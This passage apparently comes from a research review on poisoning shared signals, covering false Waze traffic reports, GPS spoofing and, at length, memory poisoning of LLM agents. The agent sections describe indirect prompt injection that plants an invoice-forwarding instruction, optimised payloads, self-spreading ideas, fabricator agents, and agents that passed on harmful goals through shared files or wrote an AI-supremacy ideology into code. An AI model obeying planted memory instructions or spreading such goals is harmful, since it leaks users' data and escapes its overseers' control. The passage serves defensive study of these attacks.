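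Wang and colleagues tested the scoring in a simulation with 10,000 real users and 1,000 false ones. When the attacker used one physical phone to meet real drivers, the algorithm ranked a randomly chosen false user below a randomly chosen real one more than 98% of the time, even after 50,000 links to real users. The attacker needed at least 500 physical phones to reduce this to 50%, which is no better than guessing. The researchers generated the meetings from a mathematical model because they had no suitable data on real drivers, so the figures could be quite different in a real city.

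The defence makes each false car more expensive to create, but it cannot detect when a real phone gives a false picture of traffic. Weckert's phones were physically on the street and could have passed the Wi-Fi test. Wang and colleagues considered even 100 phones a high cost for an attacker, but Weckert borrowed or rented 99 for an art project.

Wang and colleagues told Google about their findings, and Waze changed its app in April 2016. It stopped reporting users' positions when they were not driving and hid the start and end of their trips. These changes made it harder to track individual users, another attack the researchers had demonstrated, although Waze's documentation described them as a way to save energy. The changes did not verify traffic reports, and the researchers wrote that the problem of simulated devices still needed a practical solution.

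### Newer attacks and detectors

Research on navigation apps has concentrated on false reports from simulated users, but *Road Traffic Poisoning of Navigation Apps* (2020) points out that attackers can also falsify the satellite signals that phones use to work out their position. An honest driver's phone would then send false reports without the driver knowing. Liu and Papadimitratos (2025), in *Coordinated Position Falsification Attacks and Countermeasures for Location-Based Services*, found that popular location services still accepted false positions, and that some attacks needed less than $50 of equipment. They also warn that an affected phone can pass its false position to the provider's shared location database, which other phones use.

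Their defence compares position estimates from different combinations of satellites, Wi-Fi, mobile networks and motion sensors. Large disagreements suggest an attack. The method does not rely on any particular source being trustworthy, but it assumes that the attacker cannot block all the genuine signals. It improved detection accuracy by up to 62% over the methods it was compared with. It protects phones that receive falsified signals, but would not stop the simulated cars in Waze, which have no sensor readings to compare and send made-up positions to the server.

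A service can also look for patterns across many reports. *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (2026) does this with position data from more than 367,000 vessels. It first looks for ships that appear in impossible places or move in impossible ways, then groups these anomalies by area. One strange track could come from a faulty receiver, but many in the same area suggest that someone is interfering with the satellite signal.

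An attacker who knows how a detector works can try to keep false reports within the normal range. Eghtesad, Vorobeychik and Laszka (2026), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks in Vehicular Routing*, trained an attacker and a detector against each other in simulation to address this. The attacker adds false delays to the travel times reported for roads, aiming to lengthen everyone's journeys. The detector receives only the reported times, decides whether to raise an alarm, and is penalised for false alarms. The two sides take turns training against the strategies the other has developed so far, until neither gains much by changing.

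False traffic reports are harder to detect when drivers believe them, because they then create real congestion. Drivers avoid the falsely reported jam and crowd onto other roads, where accurate reports then look abnormal too. On a model of Sioux Falls, South Dakota, with 24 junctions and 76 road segments, the trained detector still did 14% better than the best rival method at limiting total travel time.

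The simulation is a demanding test because the attacker has full knowledge of the traffic, but it also makes defence easier by ending the attack completely after one correct alarm. A real service would still have to work out which reports to discard. Eghtesad and colleagues suggest blocking data from untrusted sources or falling back on historical averages and trusted road sensors, but historical averages would also hide a genuine accident from drivers.

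## What happens when AI agents read poisoned shared memory?

AI agents built on language models mostly leave text for each other, in memory stores, documents, program code and shared caches. One stored sentence can contain a false claim, an instruction to the agent that reads it, or both. A false entry in a routing table or a traffic map is a number, so it can mislead only about the thing it measures.

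### How text gets into an agent's memory

A language model produces its output from its context, the text it is given. That text is gone once a session ends, so developers add a memory system that saves notes for later. *SMSR* (2026), a paper on defending such systems, describes a common design. The system stores a record of each interaction with a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a new request arrives, the system picks the few records whose numbers are closest to the request's and places them before the request in the context.

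In this design, an entry's influence depends on how well it matches a request. A single note that matches a common request can reach the model every time someone makes that request, whereas an attacker on the two-branch bridge had to keep adding scent to compete with an established trail.

An attacker may not need special access, because agents save new records during ordinary work. *SMSR* points out that an adversary can insert poison through the same path an agent uses to gather useful experience. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, identify four such channels and find that agents are easier to exploit when they are designed to write and retrieve memories more aggressively. Reducing the risk may therefore also make a memory less useful.

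Text creates a further problem because a model receives facts and instructions in the same form. *SMSR* says that in agent memory "data IS instructions", since retrieved records serve as examples that shape what the agent does next. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of indirect prompt injection in which an attacker emails an instruction, disguised as the user's own preference, to forward outgoing invoices to another address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but an agent with memory might save the instruction as a preference and leak every later invoice, long after the email has left its context.

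Switching off the memory system does not necessarily stop agents from passing on harmful goals. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* describes experiments by Das and collaborators on agents whose standing instructions gave them harmful goals. When the researchers disabled the memory interface, some agents passed those goals on through shared files instead.

### Using a stranger's notes

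The Tampere University experiment by Abrahamsson and colleagues involved no attacker, but it shows how readily agents use text from an unknown writer. Pairs of agents running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, each holding half of a calculation, nearly always completed it through a shared store, but never when their stores were private.

The agents with private stores still saved their results in every run, although no other agent could read them. They were apparently keeping notes for themselves, and such notes became signals only when the store was shared.

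Whether agents found each other's notes depended on a routine reminder in the prompt to "check your workspace again before submitting". When the researchers deleted this clause, the number of runs in which any agent read another's entry fell from 50 of 50 to 1 of 50, in both the original version and the independently rebuilt one.

Timing explains much of the drop. Agents with half a calculation always checked the store on their first step, when it was still empty, and their partners typically wrote to it one step later. With the reminder, 99 of 100 such agents in the original version checked again after their partner had written. Without the reminder, none checked again, and they saved a result in 28 runs instead of 50.

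The effect was less clear in other models. For GPT-5.4 mini, deleting the reminder clause cut the number of runs in which an agent read another agent's entry from 33 to 11 in the original version. It made no clear difference in the rebuilt version, which lost many runs to badly formatted replies. Claude Sonnet 5 agents rarely read each other's entries with or without the clause, mainly because they seldom wrote anything for a partner to read.

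The main study covered nine models, which differed far more in how often they wrote to shared memory than in how often they read from it. Some saved their half of the calculation in every run, and others almost never did. In 501 runs across the two versions, an agent saw another agent's entry in a listing, and in 493 of those runs an agent read such an entry. Few agents seem to have considered where the values came from. Of 381 agents that held half of a calculation and read another agent's entry, only 21 mentioned another party in their recorded reasoning.

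In a further test, the researchers placed both halves of the calculation in the store before any agent acted, with no author and under the names that the tasks used. Across four models, both partners submitted the right answer in 378 of the 382 valid runs. One model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had never saved its half in 100 runs of the original main study, yet it used the planted values every time, so an agent can depend on traces from others even if it leaves none itself.

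This shows that the models accept a value without knowing who wrote it, at least when it is exactly what they need. It does not show how they would respond to an attack, because every planted value was correct. The agents could not check the values, and their instructions gave them no reason to distrust the store. A plausible false number would probably have worked too, but the test did not include one. An attacker would also have to guess the name agents would look up, whereas here the tasks supplied it. Because the planted values were bare numbers, the test reveals little about hidden instructions.

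Deleting the reminder would do little to protect agents from planted entries. Without the reminder, agents missed what others wrote during the run, but they still looked at the store on their first step, when a planted entry would already be there.

### From one poisoned observation to later actions

*MemoryDojo* tests hidden instructions directly, using an attacker with limited powers. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) criticise earlier demonstrations for assuming direct access to the memory store or the agent, which would require the user's credentials. Yang and colleagues let their attacker control only one piece of outside content, such as an email or a document. In the main tests, the agent reads this content once, during its first task, and the attacker does nothing more.

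The agent then works through a sequence of ordinary tasks, each in a new session. Before session $t$, the memory system retrieves material $c_t$ that seems relevant to the user's request $x_t$. After the session, it updates its memory $M$ with a record $\tau_t$ of what happened:

$$c_t = \rho(M_{t-1}, x_t), \qquad M_t = U(M_{t-1}, \tau_t).$$

Here $\rho$ is retrieval and $U$ is whatever the system does when it writes, such as extracting facts or linking notes. Each session starts with a fresh context and the attacker adds nothing more, so the poison can influence later sessions only through $M$.

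The 155 task sequences cover office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack. In 93 of them, all the tasks belong to one domain. Another 31 mix the four domains, and the remaining 31 add a long history of harmless conversations before the mixed tasks. Yang and colleagues ran the sequences with five open-source memory systems. A-MEM stores linked notes, Graphiti stores a network of relations between things, and Letta divides its memory into several layers. Mem0 stores extracted facts, and Memora links extracted facts to fuller records of what happened.

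The researchers separately measured whether the poison entered memory, whether a later task retrieved it, and whether the agent then did what the attacker wanted. The table gives the same-domain results for agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna. All columns except the last are for plain payloads, meaning unrefined hidden instructions.

| Memory system | Sequences in which the poison was stored | Later tasks that retrieved it | Later tasks in which the agent obeyed | Sequences with at least one such task | The same, with optimised payloads |
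|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% | 45.7% | 71.0% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% | 24.7% | 30.1% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% | 16.7% | 50.5% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 14.5% | 39.8% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 20.4% | 38.7% | 66.7% |

Four of the systems nearly always stored the poison. Mem0 stored it less often, possibly because it uses a language model to extract facts from each session, which can drop an instruction. Graphiti usually stored the poison but retrieved it in only a third of later tasks. In one banking run that the researchers inspected, Graphiti had saved the instruction word for word in its record of the session, but its search returned only facts about relations, which didn't include the instruction. An audit of what a memory contains could therefore overstate the danger.

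Retrieval did not always lead to action either. The share of later tasks in which the agent obeyed is the product of two rates:

$$\text{obeyed} = \text{retrieved} \times \text{obeyed when retrieved}.$$

For Letta, this is $0.65 \times 0.24$, or about 15%. In four of the systems, the agent obeyed the poison in roughly a quarter of the tasks where it retrieved it. In Mem0, it did so in about a seventh.

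The researchers then had another language model refine the payload for each memory system, using feedback from practice runs. The refined payloads affected between 30.1% and 71.0% of sequences, up from between 14.5% and 45.7%. With Letta, the agent now obeyed the payload in 46% of later tasks. Most of the increase came from the agent obeying more often once it had retrieved the poison, in 64% of cases instead of 24%. Retrieval rose only from 65% to 72%, which by itself would have brought the share of tasks in which the agent obeyed to 17%.

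With A-MEM, the agent obeyed the plain instruction immediately in 25% of sequences and during at least one later task in 46%, so a test that ended with the first session would have missed much of the effect. Payloads optimised for GPT-5.6 Luna also worked on agents running on three other models. A-MEM and Memora were consistently among the more vulnerable systems, and Graphiti was consistently the least vulnerable.

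These memories held little besides the poison when the attack began. In the long-history sequences, each memory first took in about 48 sessions of harmless conversation. Four systems still stored the poison in more than 95% of runs, but all five retrieved it less often than in mixed-domain sequences without the history. With Letta, retrieval fell from 56% of later tasks to 8%, and the agent never obeyed the poison. With the other four systems, the agent obeyed it in 1.5% to 5.3% of later tasks. The harmless notes seem to have crowded out the poison, much as flooding an environment with signals can hide a good trail.

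Even these low rates can matter over prolonged use. The mixed-domain sequences average about 22 tasks, so Memora's rate of 5.3% per task amounts to roughly one harmful action per sequence. The agent obeyed at least once in 45% of the runs with Memora.

### Poison that agents copy into new entries

An attacker's instruction can spread from the original memory entry to new ones. When an agent retrieves the instruction and obeys it, the memory system also saves a record of that session, which may repeat the instruction or describe the harmful action as something the agent has done before. *MemoryDojo* leaves retrieved text out of the records it sends to memory, so old entries are not copied directly into new ones. In this setup, new copies can come only from what the agents wrote and did, or from a memory system rewriting its older notes.

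Yang and colleagues found such copies in all five systems. Among tasks that retrieved any poison, 18% to 40% retrieved at least one copy when the payloads were plain, and 37% to 63% did when they were optimised. Most tasks that retrieved a copy also retrieved the original. The researchers suggest that several poisoned entries together can make an instruction look like an established requirement.

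An agent that follows the instruction may strengthen it for its next session, a form of positive feedback like that on an ant trail. This also makes cleanup harder, because an operator who deletes the attacker's original entry would still have to find the copies, which may use different words.

This kind of feedback can fill a memory with errors even without an attack. In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), an agent kept adding records to a store based on what it had read there. After the first step, the agent itself wrote every false record, in good faith, yet 99% of the store eventually became false. A detector that looks for text from an outsider would find nothing in such a store.

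### When several agents share one memory

The *MemoryDojo* results all concern a single agent that carries its memory from one session to the next, so they show how long poison can last but not how it passes from one agent to another. A store shared by several users creates that risk, because one person's interactions can affect everyone else's answers. *SMSR* cites MINJA, an attack on such stores that inserted its records about 98% of the time. That figure covers only storage, the stage at which poison also nearly always succeeded in *MemoryDojo*.

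The Tampere study did not establish what agents do with a false value they cannot check. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*, using false claims but no attacker. Over six rounds, six agents read fictional source documents, some false, and proposed claims for a shared store. A separate agent then answered a question using only the store.

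When the store contained one false claim and nothing to contradict it, the reader repeated the claim in 97% to 99% of cases, depending on the model. When the store contained no claims, the reader always declined to answer, so the models were able to abstain when they had no information.

A competing true claim helped considerably. When the store held one false claim and at least one true one, the reader gave only the false answer in 15% of 160 cases and both answers in another 29%. The protection weakened as false claims accumulated, and with three or more against one true claim, the reader gave only the false answer 42% of the time. Li and colleagues could measure this effect in only one kind of scenario, in which an authoritative confirmation arrived two rounds after the conflicting claims.

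They also tested whether agents make matters worse by reading the store and writing back what they find. When agents running on Claude Opus 5 could no longer read it, they proposed 2.2 claims per run instead of 8.3, but the total number of false entries only fell from 28 to 27. Rereading the store had led agents to repeat claims, true and false, without adding many new errors. This result differs sharply from that of the store that became 99% false, perhaps because Li and colleagues kept supplying their agents with outside documents.

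In the main experiments of *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), one of six agents was a "fabricator" that deliberately promoted an invented claim. The agents exchanged messages, kept private memories, and could search a simulated web, where the fabricator published articles supporting the claim. Honest agents did the same once they accepted the claim.

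When the researchers asked the models about the claims without giving them messages, memories or web access, the models accepted at most 9% of the claims. After ten rounds of interaction, between 34% and 96% of honest agents accepted them, depending on the model and on which agents could message each other. Larger models were not reliably more resistant. Among three Qwen models, acceptance rose with size, from 85% for the smallest to 94.5% for the largest. Averaged over four Qwen models, acceptance fell only from 98% for highly plausible claims to 82% for impossible ones.

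In tests with two small models, the researchers removed the fabricator halfway through. Five rounds later, acceptance of its claims had changed by less than one percentage point. A similar lock-in occurred on the two-branch bridge, where honest ants kept up the false trail after the attacker left, but the cause here may be different. In a separate test, acceptance also stayed high when honest agents never published anything, so the claims do not seem to have depended on their articles. Each agent still had its private memory of having accepted the claim, and the fabricator's own articles remained searchable. Unlike a scent trail, which fades unless ants renew it, these articles did not fade with age.

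The agents also heard from the fabricator directly, so the acceptance rates do not measure the effect of the shared web alone. In tests with one of the small models, adding articles to the web that refuted the claim reduced acceptance from 84% to 57%, while sending a correction to every agent reduced it to 28%.

In *MAPLE-Guard*, Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied attacks on memory in groups of eight agents, three of them hostile. The agents worked on tasks over three rounds, using private and shared memories. The hostile agents planted notes that looked like useful experience. Once a note moved from a private memory to the shared one, it could reach agents that the attackers had never contacted.

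Without a defence, 35% to 75% of honest agents' final answers were failures by agents that had retrieved poison, across three types of memory attack and two models. This measure can overstate the harm, because the models sometimes fail even without poison. On questions about long conversation histories, groups using Gemma 4 succeeded in 34% of tasks without an attack and 38% with one, so the poison may have made little difference. The damage is much clearer for groups using Qwen3.5 on tasks involving everyday apps, where success fell from 99% to 43%. These comparisons are approximate because the tests with and without attacks used different communication patterns.

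The damage may also accumulate. In undefended groups using Qwen3.5, success fell by 3.5 to 19.5 percentage points from the first round to the third. Xiong and colleagues note that this is consistent with agents repeatedly reusing poisoned notes but does not prove it. Their main measures record only whether agents failed, not whether they did what the attacker wanted. Attackers made up more than a third of each group, whereas detractors crippled the simulated ant colony when they made up only 3% of it.

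### Instructions to spread

A false fact spreads when agents happen to repeat it, but poisoned text can also include an instruction to pass it on. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) used an automated search to find texts that persuade agents to adopt an idea, save it in their files and spread it to others. In one experiment, agents met in pairs, exchanged messages and then lost their context, so an agent could carry the idea to its next meeting only by saving it in its files.

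Most agents that adopted the idea saved it in a file that the system loads into their instructions at the start of every session. These agents passed it on in 55% of meetings. Agents that saved it in an ordinary file passed it on in only 17%, mainly because when they next started up, they missed or dismissed the instruction to spread it.

*MemoryDojo* showed a similar pattern. In its mixed-domain sequences, agents using four of the memory systems followed the poisoned instructions less often as more sessions passed. With Letta, which gives the agent part of its memory in every session, the rate stayed at about 15%. Letta's good result with a long history may therefore mean that the existing notes kept the poison out of the part of memory that agents see in every session.

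Some models resisted spreading ideas. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to spread an idea even when it was already in its instructions, and removed it. Harmful ideas generally spread less well than harmless ones. Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's instructions made it almost immune, and some warned agents even persuaded the other agent in the conversation to delete the idea.

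A general reminder did much less against false facts. When Yu and colleagues told honest agents to think independently and judge the evidence, acceptance of the invented claims fell only from 84% to 80%. The two experiments used different models and warnings, so the comparison is loose. The difference is still plausible, because an order to copy a text into one's own instructions is unusual enough to arouse suspicion, whereas an invented product looks much like a real one.

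In the paired meetings, the idea spread between agents through messages, and files only preserved it. Papadopoulos and colleagues also studied teams of six coding agents that shared their files. One agent started with the idea and could spread it only through messages, but the agents it persuaded could also write to the shared files. In teams running on Gemini 3 Flash, some agents that adopted an ideology of AI supremacy wrote it into the project's code and start-up files, where other agents could come across it. Seriously harmful actions were rare.

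### Reports from outside the laboratory

People are already using memory poisoning to sell things. Yang and colleagues cite a Microsoft report from February 2026, *Manipulating AI memory for profit*, which describes the rise of what Microsoft calls AI recommendation poisoning. Users would have trouble noticing it, because a recommendation from a planted memory looks like any other. Yang and colleagues also cite reports from the security companies Palo Alto Networks and Socket as evidence that a single exposure can have a lasting effect on behaviour through memory.

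Poison on the public web can reach any assistant that searches there, whereas poison in one user's memory may affect only that user. Yu and colleagues describe a case that Chinese news outlets covered in March 2026. Paid services filled the web with promotional articles about a smart wristband that did not exist, and several AI assistants later recommended it as a top choice. The case closely resembles their simulated web, but one case is not enough to tell how often such campaigns succeed.

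AI agents can also communicate through shared infrastructure when no outsider has planted anything in it. Abrahamsson and colleagues describe how supposedly isolated agents coordinated through a package cache in July 2026.

Self-spreading ideas seem to have had less success so far. Papadopoulos and colleagues examined activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that had tens of thousands of them at its peak. They found several attempts to spread such ideas, but no evidence that any had spread very successfully. They also searched for self-spreading texts on a local imitation of the site, but failed until they added a conventional computer virus that overwrote the agents' instructions. Agents were warier of posts than of direct messages, and unrelated posts diluted the idea each time an agent passed it on.

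## Does letting signals fade protect the group?

In Yu and colleagues' simulated web, a fabricator's false articles stayed searchable after the fabricator had left because nothing removed them. Decay, which weakens every trace with age, would eventually have removed them without anyone having to find them, identify their author or even suspect an attack.

### Half-lives

Suppose a trace loses a constant fraction $\lambda$ of its strength per unit of time. If it starts at strength $S_0$, then after time $t$ its strength is

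$$S(t) = S_0e^{-\lambda t}, \qquad \text{with half-life } t_{1/2} = \frac{\ln 2}{\lambda}.$$

At 1% evaporation per step, the rate in the two-branch example, a forged deposit loses half its strength after about 69 steps and 99% after about 460.

A forged mark stops working at time $t = \ln(S_0/\theta)/\lambda$, when its strength falls below the level $\theta$ that readers respond to. Because of the logarithm, an attacker gains little time by making a single mark stronger. Doubling its strength adds one half-life, and multiplying it by ten adds just over three. The attacker gains much more time by renewing the mark or slowing its decay.

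### How long ant trails last

Biologists usually measure how long ants respond to a trail, because the chemical itself is hard to track. In *Decay rates of attractive and repellent pheromones in an ant foraging trail*, Robinson, Green and colleagues (2008) did this with Pharaoh's ants, which use at least three trail pheromones. The ants first laid a trail to sugar along one branch of a Y-shaped path. The researchers then removed the sugar and brushed each ant off the path once it had chosen a branch, so that no ant could renew the trail.

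The trail's attraction lasted about 33 minutes. A repellent pheromone, which the ants put on branches that lead to no food, lasted about 78 minutes. Both effects faded at about the same rate, but the repellent effect started almost twice as strong. These times depend partly on the amount of data, because Robinson and colleagues counted an effect as over once they could no longer distinguish it statistically from no effect.

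The third pheromone marks the colony's network of routes, which ants can find and reuse after several days without traffic (Jackson, Martin and colleagues, 2006, *Longevity and detection of persistent foraging trails in Pharaoh's ants*). Using both short-lived and long-lasting scents lets a colony quickly forget old food locations while remembering its routes. It would also limit a forger who could copy only the short-lived attractive scent, since each false mark would work for about half an hour, while one made with the long-lasting scent would work for days.

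Signal lifetimes vary widely between species. Fire ants, which scavenge food that soon disappears, use a recruitment scent that fades within minutes, while some ants that return to the same trees or aphid colonies lay trails that last for days. *Conditional Use of Social and Private Information Guides House-Hunting Ants* reports that all the *Myrmecina nipponica* ants tested followed a trail up to four hours after other ants had laid it, and that the trail still had some influence after about 24 hours.

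How fast a trail fades also depends on its surroundings. In *Pheromone trail decay rates on different substrates in the Pharaoh's ant*, Jeanson, Ratnieks and Deneubourg compared trails on plastic and newspaper, and Robinson and colleagues cite this as evidence that the surface changes the decay rate. *Temperature limits trail following behaviour through pheromone decay in ants* links a Mediterranean species' reduced foraging above 30°C to faster breakdown of its trails. An attacker might therefore make a mark last longer by placing it where it will fade slowly.

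All these lifetimes are for trails that no ants renew. Goss and colleagues also gave Argentine ants a long route to food and added a shorter one only after a trail had formed. In most trials, the majority of ants kept to the long route because they replaced the scent as it evaporated.

### Faster decay on the two-branch bridge

The table shows how decay competes with reinforcement in the two-branch example. It keeps the example's settings ($n=2$, $k=20$, one honest deposit per step) and changes only the evaporation rate. The group has already settled on branch A when the attacker starts forging deposits on branch B.

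| Evaporation per step | Half-life in steps | Share of ants on A before the attack | Steady forging needed to flip the group, per step | Single burst needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 139 | 99% | 0.15 units | 196 units |
| 1% | 69 | 96% | 0.10 units | 92 units |
| 2% | 35 | 80% | 0.02 units | 30 units |
| 2.5% or more | 28 or less | 50% | No lock-in to flip | No lock-in to flip |

Faster decay makes the attack easier. At 2% evaporation, an attacker who contributes about one unit in fifty can take over the trail, compared with about one in eight at 0.5%.

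Faster evaporation reduces the forging needed, even though forged pheromone evaporates just as fast as honest pheromone. If $k$ were zero, the two effects would cancel, and the steady forging needed would be about 0.21 units per step at any evaporation rate. But $k$, the attraction of unmarked ground, does not shrink when the trails do. With one deposit per step, the trails hold $1/\lambda$ units in total, which is 200 units at 0.5% evaporation and 50 at 2%. A weaker trail has less influence over ants that would otherwise choose at random, so less forged pheromone is needed to redirect them. The burst needed, $\sqrt{1/\lambda^2-4k^2}$, falls for the same reason and reaches zero when $\lambda = 1/(2k)$.

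For other exponents, the limit follows from the earlier condition for lock-in, $(n-1)T > 2k$, where $T$ is the total amount of pheromone. Substituting $T = 1/\lambda$ gives

$$\lambda < \frac{n-1}{2k},$$

which is 2.5% for these settings. The limit rises with traffic, and two honest deposits per step would double it to 5%.

Above the limit, an attacker can influence the group only while it keeps forging signals. At exactly 2.5%, forging 0.02 units per step reduces the share of ants on A from 50% to about 30%. At 5%, forging 0.11 units per step reduces it only to about 40%. In both cases, the ants return to an even split once the forging stops. However, the group can also no longer settle on one branch, even when it would benefit from doing so.

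Slow decay also makes it harder to win the group back after an attack. At 0.5% evaporation, a false trail is as hard to overturn as an honest one. In this model, faster decay makes the group easier to flip until there is no lock-in left for an attacker to exploit. Faster decay helps most with traces that the group has stopped using, which fade because nobody reinforces them.

### Explorers that ignore the trail

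Persistent trails cause similar trouble when the environment changes. In *From Pheromones to Policies*, Vellinger, Antonic and Tuci (2025) modelled swarms of the nematode worm *C. elegans* that researchers might one day engineer to communicate by pheromone. The probability that a simulated worm chooses a food patch is proportional to the patch's pheromone multiplied by the attraction of its food. Each worm adds pheromone to the patch it chooses.

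In the main test, the swarm settled on the one good patch of three. After 100 rounds, the food there lost all its attraction and another patch became good. The swarm ended up gathered at the new patch in only 13 of the 100 runs, even though each run continued for another 400 rounds. In the other runs, the worms' own pheromone kept them at a patch without good food.

Vellinger and colleagues then made 10% of the worms unable to sense pheromone, though these worms still produced it. They chose patches by food alone, and the pheromone they left at the new patch drew the others over. The swarm now moved successfully in every run.

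The researchers also varied how long pheromone persisted. When it faded quickly, the swarm adapted quickly however many explorers it had. When it lasted a long time, explorers made a large difference and could help even if they were only 1% of the swarm. Faster decay made the worms easier to redirect for the same reason it did the ants on the bridge, but for the worms, moving was the right response.

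Explorers have an advantage over decay because they gather evidence independently of the trail. On the bridge, where both branches are equally good and explorers choose at random, 30% of the ants would have to be explorers to eliminate lock-in at 1% evaporation. The worms needed far fewer explorers, probably because theirs could detect the food.

This result comes only from simulations. Vellinger and colleagues checked their model against videos of 299 real worms, but the food patches in those videos never changed. The simulations changed the food but did not include forged trails. Explorers of this kind would not follow forged pheromone themselves, but an attacker that kept depositing it could still outweigh the marks the explorers left for others.

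### False traces that do not fade in time

Signals fade only if nobody renews them, so an attacker that stays in the group can maintain a false one. *Ant swarm functional control via stigmergic Reinforcement Learning agents* (2026) describes trained agents that look like ordinary simulated ants and use the same decaying pheromone to steer a disordered swarm into forming trails. The agents were meant to control the swarm rather than sabotage it, but a saboteur could influence it in the same way.

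Decay can even favour the attacker if false traces outlast honest ones. In a simulation by Aswale and colleagues, four detractors among 1,024 ants nearly halted the colony's foraging when their marks never evaporated but all other marks did. This suggests that a digital store should set each entry's expiry date itself, since an attacker who could choose the date would pick the latest one allowed.

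Signals in some media do not decay. Paredes García points out that an expired task on a blockchain can stay marked as open, and keep attracting agents, because nobody has paid the fee to change it. One remedy is an expiry date. Another is a reward that shrinks as the task gets older, so that agents gradually lose interest. These rules could add to the fees, whereas ant pheromones evaporate on their own.

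Many proposed AI memories measure age from the last use, which creates a further weakness. In *HyphaeDB* (2026), a design for memory shared by several agents, an entry's importance falls according to

$$s(t) = s_0 \cdot 0.99^{\Delta t},$$

where $\Delta t$ is the number of days since an agent last accessed it. The half-life is again about 69, this time in days. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a more flexible curve that can delay forgetting or bring it forward, but its clock also starts at the last successful retrieval. Under either rule, poison that matches a common request never grows old, because each victim who retrieves it resets the clock. Such a rule clears out mainly the poison that was doing least harm.

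*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) instead lowers trust in an entry as the entry ages. This avoids the problem with popular poisoned entries, but only until an agent copies the poison into a new entry.

Such copying is routine. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) describes a test of a common memory design in which a language model wrote 967 derived memories from 2,795 conversational turns. Each copy gets a new date, so poison that spreads in the way Yang and colleagues observed can remain after the original expires.

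In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) measured how much survives in such copies. They gave agents invented secrets, deleted the original records and then asked about the secrets. In the main setting, a single question recovered the secret about two-thirds of the time, while matched agents that had never seen it never produced it. When the researchers also removed everything derived from the original, using provenance (the record of where each entry came from), they recovered nothing in the settings they tested. An expiry rule could work the same way if each copy inherited the age of its oldest source, but the system would then have to track those sources.

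### A decaying text store

In *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems*, Jones and Hauert (2026) gave groups of three AI agents a shared text store that decayed. The agents remembered nothing from one cycle to the next. They could send messages and write to the store, and their only standing instruction was to be curious and creative, and to "explore and play".

After each cycle, the system randomly corrupted letters and digits in the stored text, with a probability that rose with the text's age. Damage became likely after about three cycles, and the system deleted the text after about 16. The messages decayed the same way. Each of the ten main runs lasted 100 cycles, so an idea from the first few cycles had to last several times longer than its original text to reach the end.

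Many signals persisted because agents reread old entries, summarised them and wrote them out again, which restarted the fading process. Jones and Hauert looked for distinctive words and phrases that stayed in use for at least 20 cycles with no gap longer than ten cycles, and found that some invented names lasted almost an entire run.

Some groups kept adding to a few large entries, and 38% to 52% of the stored text they read was corrupted. Others wrote fresh notes in each cycle for the next one to read, which kept corruption between 5% and 18%. Two groups also put much of their content into entry names, which the system never corrupted while the entry existed. If a decay rule doesn't cover names, an attacker could write text there that stays intact until the entry is deleted.

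No one planted false claims in this experiment. But the agents preserved what seemed useful or interesting, so an appealing false claim could presumably survive too. In such a store, decay removes the text that agents neglect, so an attacker would have reason to write something they will want to keep.

Jones and Hauert caution that they did not show that decay caused the agents' behaviour, because they never ran the same groups with a store that did not decay. A test with planted claims would naturally start with the same comparison.

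### Tests of forgetting in agent memory

Few studies directly test age-based expiry against poisoning. *MemPoison* (2026), a study of attacks on three kinds of agent memory, leaves decay over time to future work. The closest experiments combine forgetting with some judgement about which entries to forget.

In *Forgetting is Not Always Bad*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) proposed a defence called DREAM. It adds a little random noise to the list of numbers that represents each memory's meaning, measures how stable the memory is, and flags unusually unstable memories as suspicious. In each round, the system multiplies a suspicious memory's weight by $e^{-\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is larger for memories that look more suspicious and smaller for those that have proved useful. Retrieval then favours memories with higher weights.

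The researchers tested this on an agent that answers questions about patient records, running on GPT-5.4 mini. One attack planted records designed to surface when a request contained a hidden trigger phrase. DREAM cut this attack's success rate from 100% to about 2%, while accuracy on harmless questions rose from 71% to 85%. It also cut the success rate of MINJA, an attack that plants records through ordinary queries, from 91% to under 2%. On a set of general-knowledge questions, MINJA still succeeded 12% of the time against DREAM, whereas a language model that audited the memories stopped it completely.

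These results are strong, but the defence depends on detecting the poison, so it loses the main advantage of simple decay. When Liu and colleagues removed the extra decay for suspicious entries, accuracy on the patient records fell from 85% to 66%, so the targeting matters. Both attacks also predate DREAM, and an attacker who knew about the noise test could try to write poison that passes it.

*Weighted Memory Tree* (2026) tested a system that folds away and suppresses old entries, using 1,118 memories, of which 409 were poisoned. When the component that folds and suppresses entries was removed, the poison persisted completely. The full system reduced persistence to almost nothing, but about 42% of attacks still succeeded. Forgetting can limit how long poisoned entries last, but it does little to protect anyone who reads them before they fade.

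Evaporation can also help when nobody is attacking. *PhGPO* (2026) trained an AI agent to plan sequences of tool use using virtual pheromone, which recorded sequences that had worked. The agent completed 20.3% of test tasks when the pheromone evaporated, 16.3% when it did not, and 16.7% with no pheromone, so traces that never faded were no better than none.

### Losing what is true but rarely needed

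Decay weakens true traces that few agents use as well as false ones. On the bridge, at 1% evaporation per step, a route that ants visit only every 500 steps keeps less than 1% of its scent between visits. At the decay rate in *HyphaeDB*, a note that agents need once a year, such as the fix for an unusual fault, falls to under 3% of its original importance between uses. HyphaeDB reduces this loss by keeping faded notes available to direct searches after it stops spreading them among agents, but an agent searching directly can then also find faded poison.

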